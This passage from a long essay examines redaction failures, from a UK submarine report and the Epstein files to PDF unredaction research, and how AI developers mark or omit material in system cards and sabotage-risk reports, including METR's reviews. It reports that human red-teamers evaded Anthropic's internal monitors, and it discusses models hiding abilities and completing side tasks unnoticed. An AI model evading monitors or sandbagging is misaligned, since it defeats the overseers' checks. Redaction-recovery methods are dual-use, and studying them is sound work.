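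Restricted access is better than delay when a few identifiable people can use the information immediately. They need permission to receive it, and they should be free to tell the public whether the secret material supports the published conclusion. If there are no such readers, the organisation may have to withhold the document. It can still announce that the document exists, describe its subject as far as safety allows and explain why it could not release a redacted version. This is more honest than publishing a redacted report that leads readers to think they have seen the evidence.

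The easiest time to deal with the problem is before anyone does the research. From 2013, HHS would fund new proposals to make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals only if they met several conditions. One, according to Epstein, was that the scientists expected to share the resulting information broadly. An AI developer planning a dangerous experiment could likewise decide what it will publish and who will see the rest, and get the necessary permissions, while it can still change the experiment.

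## The submarine safety report whose redactions could be undone

An editor can choose the right passages to redact and still fail to remove them. In February 2011 a Ministry of Defence report on nuclear submarine safety appeared on the UK Parliament's website with black bars over its sensitive passages. Anyone could read the text under the bars by copying it into another document, but the press did not notice until April.

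Commodore Andrew McFarlane, head of the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, wrote the report in 2009. The government was choosing a reactor for the submarines that would replace its Trident fleet, and he advised on how to make them as safe as reasonably possible. According to The Register's *Redaction FAIL* (2011), the report was originally marked "Restricted", one step above unclassified. The ministry released a redacted version after anti-nuclear campaigners requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

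The choice of what to redact looks sensible. Channel 4 News reported that the sections officials meant to release described the existing reactors as "potentially vulnerable" to fatal accidents and British practice as falling well short of good practice. The bars covered expert opinion on how well the fleet could withstand a catastrophic accident, and measures the US Navy used to protect its submarines. Some bars covered entire pages, according to a Daily Star story quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *UK Ministry of Defence Accidentally Post Secrets on Internet*.

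A Daily Star journalist pointed out the fault, and Computerworld reported that the ministry was "grateful". ITPro's *MoD web blunder leaks nuclear sub secrets* reports that the ministry replaced the file with an image of the pages and promised to check its past answers to information requests. But the website Cryptome had kept a copy of the original, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) published the whole report.

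Outsiders could now compare the redactions with the text underneath, which they can rarely do. The Register found the hidden text dull. The text described American reactor design only in very general terms and recommended that Britain move towards it. Some of the redactions might therefore have been hard to justify under a harm test, although an ally can object to the release of even general information about its submarines. CND accused the ministry of trying to hide its use of sub-standard reactors. That seems overstated, because the ministry had already conceded the main point in the sections it released on purpose.

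The Daily Telegraph looked at other government websites and claimed to find four similar failures from three departments, according to *Secrets revealed after newspaper uncovers technical errors in MoD data*. Later that year the ministry made the same mistake with a 22-page study of radar. ITPro's *MoD in data leak blunder* explains that someone had hidden the text only by changing the background to the same colour.

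### Text left in the file

In a PDF, a black bar and the words beneath it can be separate objects, so drawing the bar may hide the words on the page but leave them in the file.

Redaction software doesn't always solve this. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, tested 11 popular redaction tools and found that two left the full text in place. Their makers have since fixed them. They also searched an archive of about ten million US court documents and found 6,541 names that a reader could still copy from under the bars, in 710 documents, and about 140,000 recoverable words in all.

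This is the worst kind of leak because the reader gets the exact text instead of guessing. It is also the easiest to prevent, since someone at the ministry could have caught it by searching the finished file for a redacted phrase.

### Traces in the layout

The other nine tools did remove the text, but they left a gap of almost exactly the same width. In Times New Roman, a capital W is more than three times as wide as a small i, so the width of a gap rules out most of the words that might have filled it. Width alone may not be enough to identify the word, since "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are equally wide.

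Microsoft Word can leave another clue to the redacted text. When it saves a document as a PDF, it shifts letters by distances too small to see, to correct spacing errors that build up along the line. If an editor later removes a name, the remaining letters may keep shifts that depended partly on that name.

The researchers built software that rules out candidate names that would not have produced the same layout. They tested it on simulated redactions in New York Times articles and measured how much information leaked in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. A redacted surname in a typical Word document leaked about 13 bits, enough to pick out one person among 8,000.

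How much a redaction revealed depended heavily on the font. In the study's preprint, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) reported results for surnames weighted by how common they are among American voters. With files from Word 2007 to 2016, the best guess at a redacted surname was right 59 per cent of the time in Times New Roman and 81 per cent in Calibri. In Courier, where every letter has the same width, the gap revealed only the number of letters, which was less than three bits of information.

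Redactions in real documents were much harder to undo. The researchers tried 711 redacted names in documents released under the US Freedom of Information Act. For 382 of them, no name on the list fitted. The others had a median of 494 possible names, and only three could be narrowed to a single name. The researchers had more success with nine redactions in historical national security papers, where the missing words were nationalities and the list had only 509 entries. They narrowed five of these to one answer.

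The danger therefore depends mainly on how short a list of possible names the reader can start with. A stranger's name in a police file is fairly safe, but the name of one of six people at a meeting is not. If the true name isn't on the list, the software may also suggest others that happen to fit, and readers could blame an innocent person for something in the document.

The redaction of the supplier's name in the invented AI evaluation is weak. Few organisations write test questions on hazardous laboratory work, so an outsider could list the likely ones and see which names fit the width of the gap. The outsider would even know which list to draw up from the label "supplier's name, contract". The training compute figure is safer from this method because all digits have the same width in most fonts.

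### Guessing from the surrounding words

A reader may not need the file or the gap to work out what was redacted, because the mosaic argument also applies within a single page. If a report says that the director of a named laboratory objected to a test, blacking out the director's name doesn't protect them, because readers can look up who ran the laboratory.

Language models could make this kind of guessing much easier. They are trained to predict missing or following words, and their training data includes much of the public material that a human investigator would have to look up. Maxwell Bland said in a comment on security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* (2024) that his team had tried the approach. The 2023 study had judged automatic prediction of redacted words imprecise with the models of the time, but models have improved so much since then that this should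 give editors little reassurance.

Clues from the text and the layout also reinforce each other. In the Times New Roman simulation, the best guess at a surname was right 11 per cent of the time when all surnames were equally likely, and 59 per cent of the time when some were more common than others. A model's predictions of which name suits the sentence are more informative than a table of common surnames. Bland and colleagues therefore warned that removing a few neighbouring words doesn't help much if a machine can predict them.

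Recent benchmarks have focused on the editor's task. *RedacBench* (2026) tests how well language models redact 514 texts, using 187 security policies and 8,053 propositions. Using propositions makes sense because a secret is usually a fact, and the remaining text can still reveal that fact after the editor removes the sentence that states it most plainly.

Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, asked 85 people to redact personal information from a set of 200 documents. The participants agreed with the benchmark's answers on 89.4 per cent of the passages that always needed redaction, but on only 47.7 per cent of those where it depended on context. The researchers also compared 35 models and concluded that context-dependent redaction remains unsolved. These figures don't measure how often a model could recover what was cut. But contextual details are the ones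 that make inference possible, and the participants could not agree on which to remove.

An editor can also test a redaction by giving a language model the redacted version and asking what is missing. The test reveals nothing new, because the model is given only what the public will see. If the model answers correctly, the redaction is too weak, but a wrong answer is less conclusive because a reader may have a better model or know something about the subject that the model doesn't.

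### The Epstein files

In November 2025 a new US law gave the Justice Department 30 days to release its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and sex offender. The department published 4,085 PDFs on 19 December, and journalists soon claimed that readers could recover the redacted text.

Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, examined a random sample of the files for the PDF Association, an industry body. The department had redacted the sampled files properly, turning the pages into images and making the black bars part of the image, with no text underneath. The recoverable passages in the reports that Wyatt checked came from other documents that the department had published earlier, including an exhibit from a lawsuit against JPMorgan Chase. In those documents, the bars only covered the text.

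The December files still had weaknesses. Many were in Courier, a fixed-width font, so a reader could count the missing characters by comparing a redacted line with the ones above and below it. Wyatt also found leftover data in the files that showed which software the department had used. That was harmless, but hidden data can include an author's name or the place where someone took a photograph.

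Much worse failures followed in January 2026, when the department released more than three million pages. Three days later, one of its lawyers told a court that "human or technical error" had helped to expose the identities of people whom Epstein and his associates had abused. In one transcript, editors had removed a survivor's name everywhere except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) reported in July that the name was still there. It also found two copies of a call to a tip line in one set of files, only one of which hid the caller's telephone number.

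These leaks happened because the editors missed a passage or redacted two copies of a record differently, which is easy to do across millions of pages on a short deadline. Redaction software that drew better bars would not have prevented them.

The department took files down, redacted them again and put some back. CBS News' *Justice Department watchdog launches probe into compliance with Epstein files law* counted more than 47,000 files missing in late February. DW compared an early archive of the release with its own mid-February copy and found that more than 500,000 files had been removed. Some files returned after a few days, which may explain part of the difference.

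These corrections protected people from new readers, but anyone who had kept the originals could compare the two versions and see what the department had changed. DW gave each file a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file changes, and used it to find the altered files. The same comparison that helps a journalist hold the department to account can also help a stalker find the names the department was trying to protect.

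In April 2026 the department's inspector general announced an audit of how the department had identified, redacted and released the records. In November the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticised the administration's handling of the release, according to Scripps News' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

### Safer methods and the length of a gap

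Britain's National Archives had warned officials of these problems long before the submarine report. In 2006 guidance recounted by Channel 4 News, it told them to photocopy a page again after blacking it out, because people can read through marker pen by holding the paper up to the light. It also warned that few people understood how electronic formats store information, and that "cryptographic and semantic analysis techniques" might identify redacted text.

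According to Bland and colleagues, the US National Security Agency advises editors to change the words before making the PDF. The editor replaces each secret name in the working copy with meaningless text, such as a row of x's or the word "REDACTED". The PDF then contains neither the name nor any spacing that depended on it. The researchers thought this was probably the only perfectly secure way to stop a redaction leaking through the file, although a reader may still be able to guess the name from the remaining words.

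Turning pages into images, as the Justice Department did, is a useful second best. In a test with ten names from court documents, the researchers found that the possible names produced about 2,000 different gap widths in the original file but only about 250 at a common scanning resolution. That can still be enough to pick the right name from a dozen. Images are also hard to search. An editor can make the text searchable again with character recognition software, but must run it after redacting, because running it earlier creates a hidden copy of the words.

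The 2022 preprint also suggested rounding every gap to a fixed width. This protects a short name from someone testing a long list of guesses, but it also hides whether the editor removed a name or three paragraphs of test results, which readers need to know. US records law generally requires agencies to show how much they have deleted, and in some legal settings an editor may not alter the rest of the page.

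The two aims conflict less than they seem to. A redaction's length reveals the most when it hides a name or a single word, and readers gain almost nothing from knowing the length of such a short cut. Knowing the length helps them most when a long passage is missing, and in that case it reveals very little about the text. In a sample of 100 real redactions, Bland and colleagues judged 26 to be phrases too long to attack by their method. An editor can therefore replace every name with a label of standard length and describe the approximate size of longer cuts, for example "two paragraphs on test methods removed".

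Consistent pseudonyms, like those in the Senate's interrogation report, can serve the same purpose. The editor has to type them in before making the PDF, because a label placed over a name afterwards may leave the name, or a gap of its exact width, underneath.

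## What model system cards mark, summarise or leave out

The methods for recovering redacted text work only on words that somebody wrote and then covered up. AI developers also keep details out of system cards by never putting them in the draft, so the finished card has no bar or gap for a reader to notice.

Both practices appear in two long documents that Anthropic published in April 2026 about its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes in software that Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners, for defensive work. Anthropic still published a system card, its first for a model that it had not made generally available. It also published a risk report on the danger that the model might, on its own initiative, tamper with the company's systems or research and make a later disaster more likely.

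The risk report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), begins by describing its redactions. Anthropic removed text that it expected to increase the risk of misuse, as well as commercial secrets where it judged that revealing them was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Under these criteria, Anthropic weighs public benefit only for commercial secrets, so a trade secret could in principle stay in if readers needed it enough.

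Anthropic gave the full text to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to its technical staff more broadly, and promised it to "some external reviewers". It asks all of them to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. It does not name the external reviewers or explain what happens if one of them objects.

### Biology and hacking tests

The risk report has no biology results. Anthropic limited it to harm that the model might cause by itself and stated that it did not cover deliberate misuse, so the absence is not an undisclosed redaction.

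The system card covers biology at length. In one exercise, more than a dozen experts explored how far the model could help someone plan a catastrophic attack, then scored its help from 0 to 4. Anthropic explains what every score means. A 2 means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means rare insights that few experts could supply. The median score was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic also states that if at least three experts, making up a third of the group, had given a 4, it would have taken this as a meaningful sign that the model might help create new kinds of weapon.

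The same experts scored the model on eight abilities that had held back earlier models. Anthropic mentions these scores only in its description of the method. It does not name the abilities or print the scores, and instead summarises the model's strengths and weaknesses in prose. The card gives even less detail about the chemistry results. Two specialists tested the model, and the card reports only that their findings matched the biologists'.

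Anthropic is more open about the biology tests it dropped. It left out every test that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, had already "saturated", meaning the test could no longer distinguish between strong models. It also dropped a set of creative biology questions, which its expert exercise had replaced, and a set of short computing tasks, because it had found problems with their instructions and scoring. Readers who disagree with these choices can look up the old results in earlier cards.

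Anthropic reports the hacking results mostly as numbers. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known weaknesses in real software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. In another test, the model had to turn known crashes in Firefox 147 into working attacks. Anthropic noticed that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, so it ran the test again without them and published both results. Mozilla had fixed the weaknesses in Firefox 148, which made the test much safer to describe.

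Anthropic reports in general terms that the model could find security flaws unknown to the software's makers and often build working attacks on them, and refers readers to a separate blog post for more. It also summarises tests by outsiders, including a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours and that no other leading model had completed. But it identifies these testers only as "external partners", so readers cannot ask them whether the summary is fair.

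### Training and the secret research advance

The system card's section on training gives very little information and doesn't mark anything as redacted. Anthropic writes that it used a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text produced by other models. The section omits the amount of data, the size of the model and the amount of computing used.

Anthropic redacted parts of the risk report's account of training but still disclosed an error in it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a program rewards good attempts. Anthropic tries to keep the model's written reasoning out of that program's input, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to hide what it is doing. The company reported that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the program in about 8 per cent of these training episodes. It named the three types of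 task affected and said two earlier models had the same problem. A footnote in the same passage indicates that some text was removed to protect intellectual property.

The system card does contain some marked redactions. In its examples of the model failing at research work, Anthropic replaced several technical details with "[redacted]". In one example, an employee asked the model to write a tutorial on programming a particular kind of chip and caught four factual errors. Readers can still understand the failures despite the redactions. For example, they don't need to know at which step a training run had supposedly finished to see that the model wrongly declared it finished. However, Anthropic chose examples that were "straightforward to share", so the sample may leave out mistakes in its most secret work.

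A more serious removal is not marked with a redaction bar. Anthropic combines many test results into one score and tracks how fast the score rises from model to model. With Mythos Preview, the rise became between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the company divided the earlier period from the later one. A sudden acceleration could be a sign of a danger Anthropic watches for, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI.

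Anthropic concluded that human researchers had caused the gains it could identify. It had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details are "research-sensitive".

This amounts to a material redaction, because readers cannot judge the explanation without knowing what the advance was. Anthropic says that external reviewers received more detail and refers readers to its section on external testing. That section covers how well the model did on outsiders' tests, but not whether any reviewer accepted the company's explanation. One sentence giving a named reviewer's opinion of that explanation would have helped readers a great deal without revealing anything about the research.

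Anthropic's conclusion does not depend entirely on the information it withheld. The company relies most on its daily experience with the model, which does not seem close to replacing its researchers. It also surveyed technical staff, whose answers suggested that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress, partly because research also needs computing power. Outsiders can dispute that estimate, but they don't have the information to dispute the account of the advance.

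### Weaknesses in the safeguards

Inside Anthropic, automatic monitors read much of the model's work and flag suspicious actions for a human to check. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past these monitors. Anthropic published the worst result, that the monitors caught the best human-designed strategy about 0 per cent of the time, but did not describe the strategy. The careful version of the invented filter paragraph likewise kept the low success rate and left out the trick. Anthropic's example shows that a company can publish a very unfavourable finding about its own defences without explaining how to beat them.

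Anthropic says it left a fuller description of the monitors' weaknesses out of the public text to keep the details out of "future search and training data". Developers train models on text from the web, so a later Claude could learn from a public safety report how to avoid the monitors. Records law has no equivalent of this concern, but it is plausible here because the company admits that these defences rely to a significant extent on the model not knowing about them.

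The marks themselves are less useful, because none of them describes what is missing or how long it was. Anthropic marks redactions at 17 places in the report, using 13 footnotes. Twelve of the footnotes give intellectual property as the reason and one gives public safety.

The reasons given for redactions also seem loosely applied. One footnote citing intellectual property follows a sentence about requiring a second employee to approve access to the model's weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need to run it. Another comes at the end of the paragraph about keeping weaknesses out of training data, where Anthropic had just given a safety reason. That second footnote may refer to a different passage that really was a trade secret. But a reader who wants to object to a redaction needs to know the reason for it, and these labels don't reliably identify it.

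Anthropic handled its later corrections better. It revised the report on 10 April, three days after issuing it, and listed the changes at the front. One change clarified that a test had covered a key component of a monitoring system rather than the whole system.

The two documents compare as follows:

| Content | System card | Risk report | Reason given for removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry tests | Methods and main results published; chemistry summarised; some scores left out without a mark | Outside its scope | Dropped tests were saturated, replaced or faulty; none for the missing scores |
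| Hacking tests | Scores published; outsiders' tests and newly found holes summarised | Mentioned only in general terms | None in the test summaries |
| Training | Types of data summarised; amounts of data and computing left out without a mark | Some methods and errors published; other passages marked as redacted | "Proprietary" in the card; intellectual property in the risk report |
| The research advance | Conclusion published; details withheld, with a notice in the text | Not discussed | "Research-sensitive" |
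| Examples of failed research work | Published, with technical details marked as redacted | Not included | None beside the marks |
| Weaknesses in monitoring | Late discovery of problems mentioned in general terms | Test results published; details marked as redacted | Public safety, intellectual property, and keeping details out of training data |

### From GPT-4 to the latest Claude models

Developers have marked small cuts and left out large subjects since at least March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. In the system card, OpenAI printed dangerous questions with answers from an early version of the model and removed parts of some answers, so readers could see how willing the model had been to help without getting usable instructions. The accompanying technical report left out the model's size, the amount of training compute and how OpenAI had put together the training data. OpenAI acknowledged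 these omissions, citing competition and safety, and said it planned to give more detail to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the value of transparency.

The cuts to the example answers are easy to see, but OpenAI removed far more information by withholding training details, a decision it announced in only one sentence. Readers knew those details were missing but could not tell how they would have affected the safety findings.

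The conclusions in Anthropic's later cards have become harder to check from a summary. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for helping to create new chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Readers need a more detailed description of the test when a result is close to a threshold, because a small weakness in the method could reverse the conclusion.

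Some of the reasoning is also in other documents. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in hacking tests. It refers readers to its August 2026 risk report for the reasons, and that report also contains redactions. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic published a web page that summarises selected safety tests and refers to the full card. Someone who starts from that page may have to read three documents to follow one argument, and the shorter documents don't mark where they omit material from the longer ones.

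Even a full table of scores can mislead without its notes. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes results on a hacking test called CyScenarioBench, with a footnote explaining that each company's scores come from different tasks. A reader who missed the footnote might assume the scores were directly comparable.

### When fewer black bars mean less information

A developer that writes its training compute figure into a safety report and then redacts it tells readers more than one that never writes the figure down, even though the redacted report looks more secretive. Its readers know that a figure exists and which argument it belongs to, and they can ask for it. An outside reviewer who sees the full text, as METR has for some of Anthropic's reports, can also say whether the figure matters. If the figure was never written down, comparing the full text with the public version would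 not reveal the omission.

The number of redactions therefore depends on how much a developer wrote before redacting, as well as on how much it is hiding. If journalists and regulators treat every redaction as a bad sign, they will encourage AI companies to follow the Janssen official's advice and leave details out from the start.

Readers can find unmarked omissions by asking every developer the same questions. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) does this in its transparency index, most recently in December 2025. The center's *Anthropic Transparency Report* covers the Claude 4 models, which came out about a year before Mythos Preview. The first 18 questions are about training data, and Anthropic scored a point on three of them: how it acquires data, how its web crawler works and how it tells users that it may train on their conversations.

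For most of the others, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and withheld to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. These included the size of the training data, its mix of languages and subjects, and the sources of licensed data. To earn the point for size, a developer needs to give the amount of each type of data to only one significant figure, such as three trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). A number that rough seems unlikely to help a rival.

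Stanford CRFM's index does not require full disclosure for every point. A developer can earn the point on how it pays for licensed data by saying that its contracts forbid it to reveal the terms. Anthropic did not earn that point because it gave only its general commercial reason for withholding the information and did not claim that a contract prevented disclosure.

Stanford CRFM denied Anthropic a point partly because of the word "including". Anthropic had written that it used several methods of cleaning and filtering data, "including deduplication and classification" (removing repeated text and sorting text by type), which left it unclear whether the list was complete. The wording could cover two methods or twenty. The same phrase appears in the card for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and in Anthropic's summary for Sonnet 5.5.

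The index measures openness in general, and much of it has little to do with catastrophic risk. For example, a company could name every licensed newspaper in its training data without disclosing anything useful about biological weapons. STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, is a better guide to whether readers can judge the results of those tests.

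### Developers' reasons for leaving details out

Anthropic similarly told Stanford CRFM that disclosing licensed data sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". That seems right for licensed data, but the argument is weaker for data filtering. A reader might reasonably want to know whether a developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, and they can't tell from the word "classification".

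Competition is a reason to withhold details of how to build a better model. If Anthropic had described the research advance behind Mythos Preview, other companies could have tried to copy it, and those with weaker safeguards might have caught up faster. But competition is little reason to withhold an independent opinion on whether people or AI made the discovery.

Developers also need to protect their tests. For Mythos Preview, the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied a task in which the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and then design better ones. Anthropic kept the sequences secret but explained the task, time limit and scoring, and compared the model with 57 people who had taken the same test. The comparison is useful because Dyno had not published the sequences or the objectives, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. The model's average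 score put it in the top quarter of those people, though it did not beat the best of them.

The last argument for leaving material out is that system cards are already very long, and repeating every old test would make the important results hard to find. That makes Anthropic's decision to drop saturated tests sensible, and it listed what it dropped in only a few lines.

### Reading one virus experiment

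One trial in the Mythos Preview card is a useful test case for both the critics' demands and the developers' reasons. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, up to 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored each procedure on a 96-point scale and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the process.

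Six participants could use only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its usual refusals. The Opus group averaged 6.6 critical failures and the Mythos group 4.3. Mythos Preview also did the task five times without a human participant, averaging 4.0. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and both Mythos averages were well above that.

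In an earlier trial, a group using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the group using its successor. Anthropic notes that the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours over four days rather than three. Either the extra day matters, or a difference of one failure means little in groups of about ten people. Both possibilities make the improvement from 6.6 to 4.3 look less certain, and readers could not have seen this if the card had given only those two numbers.

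A reader can also question whether the threshold should apply to the average participant, since an attack might need only one unusually capable person. The best procedure written with Mythos Preview had just two critical failures, but so did the best one written with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic points out that even a perfect procedure would be difficult for experts to carry out.

None of this tells anyone how to make a virus, but a list of the 18 critical failures would, because it would show which mistakes to avoid. The participants' procedures and the model's best answers would be dangerous for the same reason. Anthropic leaves all of these out without marking the omissions. Few readers would want them published, but Anthropic could easily add a sentence saying that they were left out.

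The account of this trial also omits facts that would neither reveal a trade secret nor help an attacker. It leaves out who graded the procedures and whether they knew which group had written each one. A grader who expected the newer model to do better might have been more generous to its users. Participants also used an earlier snapshot of the model than the one Anthropic released. The company says that automated tests showed similar capabilities, but gives no figures.

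The figures critics favour, such as the size of the training data or the amount of computing, would also do little to help a reader judge whether twelve biologists wrote better procedures than ten others.

In the card's next trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic biological agent, and external experts graded the plans. According to the card, no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and the results were similar to those for earlier models. This trial is much harder to judge than the previous one because the card gives no scores. Anthropic could have printed how many plans fell at each level of a scale like the one it used for the expert exercise, since those counts would reveal nothing about what was in the plans.

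## The outside check on redactions in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report

Anthropic had already tried an outside check on its redactions in 2025. It gave METR both the full and the redacted version of a report on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and asked METR to publish its opinion of the redactions.

The report assessed sabotage risk, the danger that a model acts harmfully on its own initiative and contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) judged this risk very low but not negligible. It called the report a pilot, and its safety policy did not yet depend on the result, because Opus 4 was less capable than the models for which Anthropic expected to need such an argument. Both sides therefore had less at stake than they would with a more dangerous model.

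### How METR judged the redactions

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic sent a small team at METR a draft of the report with proposed redactions and replacement text. The team also had the original wording, so it could check whether the replacements were fair. It could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The report and METR's review both went through several revisions before they came out in October.

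METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four criteria, which Anthropic later adopted in its Responsible Scaling Policy:

- **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic had given in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
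- **Materiality:** whether any redaction affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report.

METR described the redactions as relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred.

METR's confirmation that the report has no unmarked cuts is more useful than the marks themselves, because readers can't tell from the black bars whether anything else was removed. A reviewer can check this by comparing the versions.

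Anthropic gave two reasons for the redactions, misuse and commercial sensitivity, and later gave the same two for Claude Mythos Preview. METR agreed that everything removed fell into one of these categories and that competitors would plausibly benefit from the details. It also found the redactions reasonable on balance, because it judged that publishing any of the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or would even have done some harm.

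METR's verdict was clear, but it gave only general reasons for it. Readers cannot see how METR weighed any single passage, or whether Anthropic could have cut a sentence instead of a paragraph. The four criteria do not include a separate test of whether Anthropic redacted no more than necessary.

### The estimates of how much the models differed

METR treated only one group of redactions as material. These passages explained how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

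Anthropic's first main claim was that Opus 4 could not reliably carry out highly complex tasks. It based this partly on experience with earlier Claude models, which had been unreliable in both testing and public use. That experience was evidence about Opus 4 because Anthropic had built it with broadly similar methods and at a broadly similar scale.

Continuity also made it less likely that Opus 4 was hiding its abilities. If it were, Claude models would have had to change quickly from genuinely unreliable to reliable and able to fake unreliability.

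The argument works only if the step from one model to the next was fairly small. Developers measure the step partly in effective compute, the amount of computing they would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. If a company uses twice as much computing and makes its methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. The figure could therefore help rivals work out how much a company's methods have improved, so Anthropic had a good commercial reason to redact it.

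Anthropic had removed information that METR relied on to form its own view of what Opus 4 could do and to accept that the report also covered Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. The final public version then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute used to train Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought it appropriate to keep the estimate and the details themselves secret.

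Readers of the new text know that an estimate exists, which claim depends on it and who has seen it, but they can't tell whether effective compute rose twofold or twentyfold. A rough range would have helped them more, because outside experts could have compared it with the increases between earlier models, although rivals could have used it too.

Read literally, METR's materiality criterion covers only redactions behind its disagreements with Anthropic, so it would have missed this group, which supported points on which the two agreed. METR was right to report these redactions anyway, because readers need to know when a reviewer's agreement depends on evidence they can't see.

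### What METR could not verify or publish

METR could not directly verify the effective compute estimates. Anthropic at first explained little of its method, but later described how it had estimated the gains from better algorithms, and whether Opus 4's final score on a coding test fitted the trend from earlier in its training. So METR could confirm that the material redactions covered what Anthropic said they covered, but not that the underlying numbers were right.

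METR also looked for problems that comparing the two versions would not reveal. It gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm. One, which directly addressed silent omission, was that Anthropic had shared everything its researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers, and it did not disclose which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

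To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it finished its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee is a small sample for a checklist that covers training, testing and undisclosed abilities.

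The questions did uncover one mistake. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Reading an unredacted copy of the original draft would not have revealed the mistake, because Anthropic had not known about it.

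METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed its text before publication. A company could use such a review to soften criticism. METR said the review was reasonable because the information was so sensitive, and that both sides informally understood its purpose was to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions about safety. The review did not change METR's conclusions, takeaways or tone, and Anthropic made no changes to the text.

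METR does not accept payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it depends on developers for access, and it can't do another review like this one unless a developer invites it back. METR also has little to enforce if a company ignores an informal understanding, though nothing in the 2025 review suggests that Anthropic did.

The public also saw only the final version of METR's criticism, which listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues. An earlier version had listed 17 minor and 6 significant ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by improving its report, but readers could not see what Anthropic's first draft had got wrong.

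### The five redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 report

METR used the same criteria in early 2026 on Anthropic's sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions, each with a footnote giving a reason.

Four of the footnotes cited intellectual property as the reason for the redaction. METR found that one of those four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The fifth footnote cited public safety, and METR would have added operational security. These are small corrections, but only someone with the full text could make them. Readers of the later Mythos Preview report could suspect that a label was wrong but could not check.

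METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little harm. Redacting that information therefore broke the usual rule that an editor should remove only what would do harm. METR did not identify the passage, so readers who want the information don't know which footnote to ask about.

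The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, but some of the information Anthropic shared privately had more. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the report, and the answers settled some of its objections and weakened others. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have put those answers in the report.

In one answer, Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in a published experiment on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic said the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The information was absent from the report rather than redacted, and the public knows about it only because METR mentioned it.

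The extent of Anthropic's control over the review itself was also clearer than in 2025. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It stated in an appendix that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

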